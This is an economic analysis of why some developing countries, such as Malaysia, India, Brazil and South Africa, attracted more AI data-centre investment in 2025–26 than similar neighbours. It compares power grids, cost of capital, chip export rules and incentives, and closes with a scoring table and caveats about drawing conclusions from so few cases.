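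The case for hosting data centres early is that a lasting industry could grow around them. *Powering Innovation*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that data centres store data but also serve as infrastructure for research, new companies and advanced manufacturing. Malaysia's government hopes that the computing power will create high-value jobs, but The Star's *AI economy* (2026) questions whether it will.

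The best evidence that a large investment benefits other local firms comes from factories. Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti compared American counties that won a very large plant with the runners-up for the same plant. Five years later, existing factories in the winning counties were about 12% more productive than those in the losing ones. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar studied more recent American deals and found more jobs in the subsidised company's own industry but little sign of gains beyond it. A chip-packaging plant that trains thousands of technicians is much more like these factories than a data centre with 100 staff is.

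Hosting a data centre also does little to improve local companies' access to computing. A start-up in Kuala Lumpur can rent chips in Singapore over a fast cable, and a data centre in Johor may have sold its whole capacity to one foreign tenant. A condition like Brazil's 10% commitment could change that, but only if local companies can afford the capacity and the government checks that they receive it.

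The case for a limited subsidy is strongest for a country's first few projects. Builders and utilities learn from them how to serve later ones, as falling costs in Lagos suggest, so the company that funds an early project doesn't capture all the benefit. The argument weakens with each new project, but the subsidy may be hard to remove. An economic analysis for the State of Georgia concludes that tax incentives may not be the main factor in choosing a site, but that repealing them could signal a worse business climate to companies planning to expand. If the original law set an end date, a government could stop the subsidy without appearing to break a promise.

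## Why have some countries outdrawn others that look similar?

Malaysia has attracted more data-centre investment than Indonesia, India more than Pakistan, Brazil more than Mexico, and South Africa more than Kenya. The reasons differ from pair to pair. Malaysia could connect large sites quickly when Singapore stopped approving them. India had the customers and cheaper capital that Pakistan lacked. Brazil owes most of its lead to one Chinese company. Microsoft's planned campus in Kenya stalled after the government declined to guarantee that it would buy enough of the campus's computing capacity.

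### Malaysia and Indonesia

The region's data-centre hub grew up in Johor, the Malaysian state that a causeway and a bridge join to Singapore, although Indonesia looked like the likelier host. Indonesia has about eight times Malaysia's population and an economy three times as large, and its island of Batam lies about 20 kilometres across the water from Singapore. Google opened a group of data centres in Jakarta in 2020, and Amazon followed in 2021, three years before it opened its centres in Malaysia.

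Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021, too little for a single large AI customer. Singapore's pause on new sites, from 2019 to January 2022, led developers to build across the border. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters story, puts Johor's gain from the pause at $35 billion, with Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba among the investors. Some of that money would probably have come anyway, because demand for AI computing grew rapidly after the pause ended.

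The early data-centre operators in Johor wanted to serve Singapore from just across the border. A site 60 kilometres from the city centre adds less than a millisecond to each exchange of data. The Chinese operator GDS announced a campus in a Johor industrial park in 2021, and its international arm, now called DayOne, has become one of the largest operators in the region. Landowners had large industrial parks ready for building. Peninsular Malaysia's power plants could produce about 7 gigawatts more than the record peak demand, and in 2023 the utility Tenaga Nasional began fast-tracking data-centre connections.

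AI companies arrived next. In late 2023 the Malaysian conglomerate YTL announced that it would build AI data centres in Johor with Nvidia. ByteDance followed in 2024 with a plan to spend about RM10 billion ($2.1 billion) in Malaysia, and other Chinese firms rented chips there that they could not import into China.

Banks then became more willing to lend. The first developer in a new place has to persuade them that tenants will come, while later ones can point to full buildings nearby. DayOne raised RM15 billion for Johor in 2025 and another RM15 billion ($3.67 billion) from seven banks in October 2026, according to *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026). The second loan came five weeks before the US began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, so it doesn't show how lenders see Johor under the new rule.

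Batam is about as close to Singapore as Johor is, but it has its own small grid, with peak demand well under 1 gigawatt. A 500-megawatt campus there would need a new power station, while the same campus in Johor would add about 2.5% to the peninsula's peak demand. Java has a much larger grid, which had spare capacity for years, but the state utility sells nearly all the power and generates most of it from coal. A hyperscaler that has promised to use renewable energy therefore has trouble buying it there.

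The two countries also attracted different customers. Data centres around Jakarta mainly serve Indonesians, so the country's large population brought in the cloud companies early but gave a Singaporean bank or a Chinese AI developer no reason to put its computing there.

Indonesia attracts foreign investors, but much of their money goes into processing minerals and making batteries. It still received more FDI than Malaysia in 2025, according to UNCTAD, although its inflows fell from $25 billion to $21 billion while Malaysia's rose by 51%.

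Johor's lead is smaller in finished data centres than in planned ones. The property consultancy JLL, cited by AsiaOne, expects planned projects to raise the state's capacity eightfold to 7,000 megawatts, so about 875 megawatts were running in mid-2026. The research firm Arizton puts the pipeline for all of South-East Asia, led by Malaysia, at 6,000 megawatts (Stan, 2026, *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*). JLL's figure for Johor alone is larger, so the two firms must treat early-stage projects differently.

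Johor will struggle to supply enough electricity if companies build every data centre they have planned. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 22,000 households. At that rate, 7,000 megawatts of data centres would use as much as about three million households, and Johor has roughly one million. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects a slower build-out, with data centres accounting for about 40% of the state's electricity demand by 2035.

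In 2026, residents near a complex at the southern tip of Johor held Malaysia's first protests against a data centre. New projects in the state must now show where their electricity will come from, and Selangor, the country's richest state, wants 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that inquiries about Thailand were rising, though he still ranked Johor among the most stable locations. Two months later, Thailand asked developers to pause 49 projects, so companies leaving Johor may face similar objections there.

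### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan inherited the same legal tradition, teach many of their engineers in English and have frequent power outages. They fought for four days in May 2025, but this did not deter every investor. Google announced its largest project in India five months later.

Google plans to spend $15 billion over five years on a campus in the Indian port city of Visakhapatnam with AdaniConneX and Airtel, which UNCTAD lists as a $14.5 billion project by Alphabet. In December 2025 Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years and Amazon more than $35 billion by 2030. Neither promise appears in UNCTAD's list of developing Asia's ten largest projects, probably because both are company-wide budgets rather than spending on a single site. Amazon's figure includes its online shop and warehouses as well as its data centres, so adding the three figures would overstate the investment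 in AI.

The data-centre money came during a poor year for other projects in India. UNCTAD's total value for greenfield announcements there fell from $111 billion in 2024 to about $74 billion in 2025, while information and communication technology became the largest sector. India had roughly 1.5 gigawatts of data centres running at the end of 2025, most of them in Mumbai and Chennai. Google's spending runs to 2030, so its campus can have added little to that capacity so far.

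Pakistan tried to attract similar companies with spare electricity. In May 2025 its finance ministry set aside 2 gigawatts for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. The country had about 46 gigawatts of power plants, far more than it used, partly because households and factories had bought large numbers of solar panels. The government still had to pay many private plants for being available, whether or not they ran.

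Selling that power cheaply could have helped the budget. If fuel costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour and a bitcoin miner pays 8 cents, the extra cent goes towards payments the state owes anyway. With 2,000 megawatts running all year, that would add up to about $175 million. But Pakistan depended on an IMF loan programme, and in July 2025 the country's top power official told senators that the Fund had not agreed to a subsidised price for miners.

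Pakistan's offer appears to have produced no large AI campus by late 2026. In December 2025 the country's new digital-asset regulator gave preliminary clearance to Binance and HTX, but both run cryptocurrency exchanges, which don't need hundreds of megawatts. UNCTAD's list of the largest projects in developing Asia, the smallest of which is worth $3.5 billion, includes none in Pakistan.

Cheap power suits a bitcoin miner much better than an AI company. A miner's main running cost is electricity, and it can switch off when the grid is short of power. An AI company spends most of its data centre money on chips and has to keep the centre running for its customers. Pakistan's cost of capital is also much higher than India's, at about 15.1% (the same as Kenya's) compared with 9.4%.

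| Yearly cost per megawatt of AI computing ($ million) | India, 9.4% | Pakistan, 15.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 7.79 | 8.97 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | 1.58 | 2.25 |
| **Total before electricity** | **9.37** | **11.22** |

The table uses the American purchase prices from the earlier cost example. The gap is $1.85 million a year, and a megawatt of servers uses only about $0.57 million of electricity a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, so even free power in Pakistan would offset less than a third of the gap. A hyperscaler spending its own cash would face a smaller gap, but it has other reasons to prefer India.

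One reason is market size. India's economy is about ten times as large as Pakistan's, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all opened data centres in India between 2015 and 2017. None of them has a comparable group of data centres in Pakistan. Another reason is access to chips. Since November 2023, Pakistan has been on the list of countries that need an American licence for advanced AI chips, and India is not on it.

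Pakistan has difficulty attracting foreign money in general, not only for AI. India received $39 billion of South Asia's $46 billion of foreign direct investment in 2025, leaving about $7 billion for all the other countries in UNCTAD's group for the region.

### Brazil and Mexico

Brazil and Mexico are Latin America's two largest economies and together receive almost two-thirds of its FDI. In 2025, companies announced about $69 billion of greenfield investment in Brazil, while announcements in Mexico fell from $44 billion to $24 billion. Without ByteDance's campus, Brazil's total would have been about $28 billion, slightly more than Mexico's.

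Mexico probably drew more than Brazil in 2024. In January, UNCTAD estimated that Brazil's total had fallen by 20%, leaving out the ByteDance project. That implies a 2024 total of about $35 billion, less than Mexico's. Mexico's total then fell by 45%, so it would have lost ground to Brazil even without the ByteDance project.

ByteDance's campus is at Pecém, a port and industrial zone near Fortaleza in the state of Ceará. TikTok, which ByteDance owns, announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion) there. Its partners are Omnia, a data-centre developer owned by the Brazilian investment firm Pátria, and Casa dos Ventos, a wind-power company that plans to supply the site from new wind farms. The north-east has surplus wind power, and the grid operator approved the connection after first refusing it.

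The first phase needs about 300 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI centre costs $44 million a megawatt, which would put the first phase at about $13 billion, a third of the announced sum. The rest must cover later phases, replacement chips, or both. ByteDance can cut the later phases if demand weakens, so the first phase is a safer guide than the announced sum to what Brazil will get.

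ByteDance plans to open the campus in 2027, so in late 2026 it is at most under construction. Members of the Anacé, an Indigenous people who live nearby, object to the project's likely effects on their land and water. ByteDance also now needs an American licence to import advanced chips. It could fill the halls with ordinary servers to store and send videos, but that would be a much smaller investment in AI.

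Brazil has also attracted investment from companies other than ByteDance. Amazon opened data centres in São Paulo in 2011, thirteen years before it did so in Mexico, and in 2024 Amazon and Microsoft together promised almost 25 billion reais more. Large electricity users in Brazil can buy directly from generators, which makes it easier to sign long contracts with wind and solar farms.

Mexico has a data-centre hub too, in the central state of Querétaro, where Microsoft and Google opened sites in 2024 and Amazon did in January 2025. In September 2025 the American developer CloudHQ announced a $4.8 billion, 900-megawatt campus there. The project isn't on UNCTAD's list of the region's largest for the year, though it would have ranked second, ahead of a $3.3 billion renewable-energy project in Mexico. It may be missing from the database, valued lower or counted in an earlier year. Mexico's data-centre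 total could therefore be higher than the official figures.

Developers in Querétaro have complained about a shortage of transmission lines, and the state has little water. A 2025 law guarantees Mexico's state-owned utility at least 54% of the country's electricity generation, which leaves less room for private contracts. UNCTAD names transport and energy infrastructure as the main bottlenecks for companies that want to move production to Latin America.

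Trade policy probably hurt Mexico more than its electricity supply did. Most of the lost announcements were for factories that export to the United States, and UNCTAD thinks uncertainty over tariffs may only have delayed some of them. A data centre serving Brazilians doesn't face this uncertainty, because American tariffs don't apply to videos or cloud services used in São Paulo.

Mexico also had a political drawback for a Chinese company. The United States was pressing Mexico to limit Chinese investment, and in December 2025 Mexico's Congress approved tariffs of up to 50% on many Asian goods. ByteDance has not explained why it preferred Brazil, but Brazil offered a large audience, spare wind power and friendlier relations with China.

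Mexico remains far ahead of Brazil in server assembly, where being close to American buyers is an advantage. Which of the two countries ranks higher therefore depends on whether one counts data centres or factories.

### Kenya and South Africa

In March 2024 G42, the Abu Dhabi AI group, announced a 100-megawatt campus in Kenya that could grow to 1 gigawatt, according to Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft joined the plan two months later, during Kenyan President William Ruto's visit to Washington. Zawya reported that the companies promised to invest $1 billion at Olkaria, in the Great Rift Valley, and to open the first phase within two years. Olkaria's geothermal plants run day and night, so the site would have had steady renewable power.

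The developers never broke ground on Microsoft's data center campus in Kenya. At a meeting in August 2025, Kenyan officials and Microsoft executives recognised that it would miss its May 2026 opening date. Kenya's technology ministry had asked the Treasury to approve the release of funding, but the Treasury did not, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

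Ruto blamed electricity, telling a meeting in Nairobi in 2026 that the data centre would need a third of the country's roughly 3,000 megawatts. That is true of the full 1 gigawatt but not of the first phase. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) quotes an investment official, Sandy Okoth, who puts Kenya's peak demand at about 2,400 megawatts, which would leave a reserve of about 600 megawatts.

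| Data centre added | Peak demand (megawatts) | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 25% |
| First phase, 100 megawatts | 2,500 | 20% |
| Full campus, 1,000 megawatts | 3,400 | −12% |

Kenya had enough installed capacity to supply the first phase and keep its reserve margin above the 15% that planners commonly want. The real margin is thinner because wind farms and dams often produce less than their full capacity. Ruto also had a political reason to stress the shortage, since he was using the project to argue for a $38 billion infrastructure programme before the 2027 election.

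According to other accounts, the main obstacle was the contract. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft wanted the government to promise to buy a set amount of computing every year, but Kenya would not commit to as much as the company asked. Okoth described a similar dispute over G42's request for state guarantees for the whole expansion, which would have left taxpayers with the risk of a private project.

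Neither side has published the amount. At the American cost given earlier, $9.63 million a year for a megawatt of AI computing, buying half of the 100-megawatt first phase would cost about $480 million a year, more than 2% of Kenya's tax revenue. Ordinary cloud servers would cost much less. At Nairobi's building costs, a 100-megawatt centre comes to about $970 million without servers, so the announced $1 billion would have left little to buy them.

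Microsoft had a reason to ask, because East Africa's existing customers could not have filled the first phase. The region's data centres had a combined live load of about 30 megawatts, according to a 2025 industry estimate that allAfrica cites, so the first phase alone would have more than tripled that load.

The project has not been formally cancelled. John Tanui, the senior official at Kenya's information ministry, said in 2026 that talks continued but the plan needed "some structuring" (Quartz, 2026). In September Microsoft put a specialist in government relations in charge of its East Africa business (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*). The following month it reportedly told staff that it was closing the engineering operations of its Nairobi development centre (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering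 Operations*). If that report is right, Kenya is losing engineering jobs while it waits for the campus.

Smaller projects have gone ahead in Kenya. Digital Realty, an American operator, launched a new $80 million centre in Nairobi in September 2026 (Bwire, *Digital Realty Invests $80 Million in Nairobi Data Center*, 2026). Nxtra, part of the phone company Airtel Africa, began building a 44-megawatt centre outside Nairobi in 2025. Oracle chose to put its cloud servers in a local operator's building and was still preparing to open in November 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* (2026).

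South Africa's data centres grew despite much worse power cuts than the Kenyan campus would have caused in its first phase. Eskom, the state utility, cut power on a rotating schedule for years, most severely in 2023. Teraco, the country's largest data centre operator, used 399 gigawatt-hours in 2025, three times its 2021 figure, according to *Teraco's electricity consumption triples in four years* (McLeod, 2026). That is an average of about 46 megawatts, more than all of East Africa's data centres combined.

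Banks, insurers and retailers in South Africa kept buying data centre space through the blackouts, while operators ran generators. Microsoft opened cloud data centres in Johannesburg in 2019, Amazon opened some in Cape Town in 2020, and Google followed in Johannesburg in 2024. Microsoft didn't need a purchase guarantee from the government because private companies were already customers. In April 2026 it announced another $329 million for South Africa, which The Next Web describes as partly a hedge against the delay in Kenya. The sum is close to the 5.4 billion rand that Microsoft promised in March 2025, so the two announcements may overlap.

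Electricity has since become a reason to invest in South Africa. The country has gone from blackouts to relative abundance, according to *Geordin Hill-Lewis holds the key to South Africa's data centre future* (Schutters, 2026). Large users can also buy from private power producers and pay to move the electricity over public lines. Teraco (2026) announced that its Cape Town centres began receiving wind power this way in September 2026. Kenya's government has pushed for similar rules since the Microsoft talks ran into trouble.

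Projects in South Africa are growing but are still small by Asian standards. In July 2026 Cape Town approved two centres with a combined load of about 174 megawatts (Whitehead, 2026, *Cape Town Approves Two Hyperscale Data Centres Totalling ~174MW*). TechCentral's *Green light for massive new Cape Town data centres* (2026) compares such a load to Teraco's entire installed capacity. Johor has plans for forty times as much. Equinix, an American operator, is expanding its Johannesburg site to 24 megawatts but has not built on the land for a 7.5-billion-rand expansion (Whitehead, 2026, *Equinix Scales Johannesburg Data Centre to 24MW*).

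Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) estimates that Africa has only 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity. Its projects are small, which is partly a sensible response to low demand. If a developer in Nairobi built 100 megawatts at once and signed customers for 10 in the first year, the empty 90 megawatts would cost about $140 million that year at a 15.1% cost of capital. A developer that built 10 megawatts at a time would avoid most of that loss, but it would pay more for each megawatt and never become large enough for a company that wants to train AI models.

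Small grids limit projects too. Rwanda has about 406 megawatts of generating capacity, so one 100-megawatt centre would take about a quarter of it. Some developers propose to avoid the grid. Amaco, a Greek energy group, wants to build a $1.5 billion AI centre in Mombasa with its own power supply (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). This is only a proposal, and a private power station would increase the amount investors have to risk in Kenya.

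African customers pay a lot for scarce computing. In May 2026 an Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a world average of $7.32, according to a price-tracking company cited by allAfrica. The company blames limited supply and high energy costs, but energy can explain very little of the gap. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so the electricity would cost about 39 cents an hour even at 30 cents a kilowatt-hour. Expensive capital and chips that sit idle between customers probably matter more.

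### Eight countries, six factors

The table scores each country from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) as a site for a large AI data centre and lists the more successful country of each pair first.

| Country | Power | Cost of capital | Skills | Home market | Chip access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 (now 2) | 3 |
| Indonesia | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 (now 2) | 3 |
| India | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
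| Pakistan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Brazil | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 (now 2) | 3 |
| Mexico | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| South Africa | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Kenya | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Three columns follow fixed rules. Cost of capital gets a 3 for a country risk premium below 2%, a 2 for 2–5% and a 1 for anything higher. Indonesia's and Mexico's premiums are estimated at about 2.5%, because Moody's rated both between Thailand and India. Home market gets a 3 for a GDP above $1 trillion and a 1 for a GDP below $300 billion. Chip access gets a 3 if nobody needs an American licence, a 2 if American companies are exempt and a 1 if every buyer needs one. The main scores are for 2025, when companies announced most of these projects, and "now" means since 19 November 2026.

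The other three columns are judgements. Power measures how likely a site is to get 100 megawatts within about two years. Pakistan scores only 2 despite its power surplus because its power lines are weak. Skills measures the supply of engineers, and incentives measures offers that a data-centre company could actually use.

Power and the cost of capital each favour the more successful country in three pairs. Power does not distinguish India from Pakistan, and the cost of capital does not distinguish Brazil from Mexico, whose raw premium is slightly lower. Skills and incentives each distinguish the countries in two pairs. A large home market helped India and South Africa, but Malaysia outdrew Indonesia with a smaller one. Chip access favours the more successful country only in the case of India and Pakistan. Since November 2026 the rule on chip access has favoured Mexico over Brazil, which could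 narrow Brazil's lead.

Adding up the scores would be a mistake because Indonesia would tie with Brazil, and Mexico with South Africa, although the countries in each pair attracted very different amounts of investment. The totals would also give skills the same weight as power, even though a data centre needs about one worker per megawatt.

Eight countries are too few to establish which factor matters most. If none of the six factors had any effect, and a coin toss decided which country in each pair had the advantage on each factor, a given factor would still favour the successful country in at least three of the four pairs 5 times out of 16. With six unrelated factors, the chance that at least one would do so is 89%. Anyone scoring the countries in 2026 also knows which ones succeeded, which can influence their judgements.

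The pairs aren't independent either. Microsoft expanded in South Africa partly because of the delay in Kenya, and Johor's boom began with a decision in Singapore that could have helped Batam instead. The Brazilian result depends on a single choice by ByteDance. If it had picked Querétaro over Ceará, Mexico's total for 2025 would have been about $65 billion and Brazil's about $28 billion, and the same table would seem to show that a weak grid doesn't matter.
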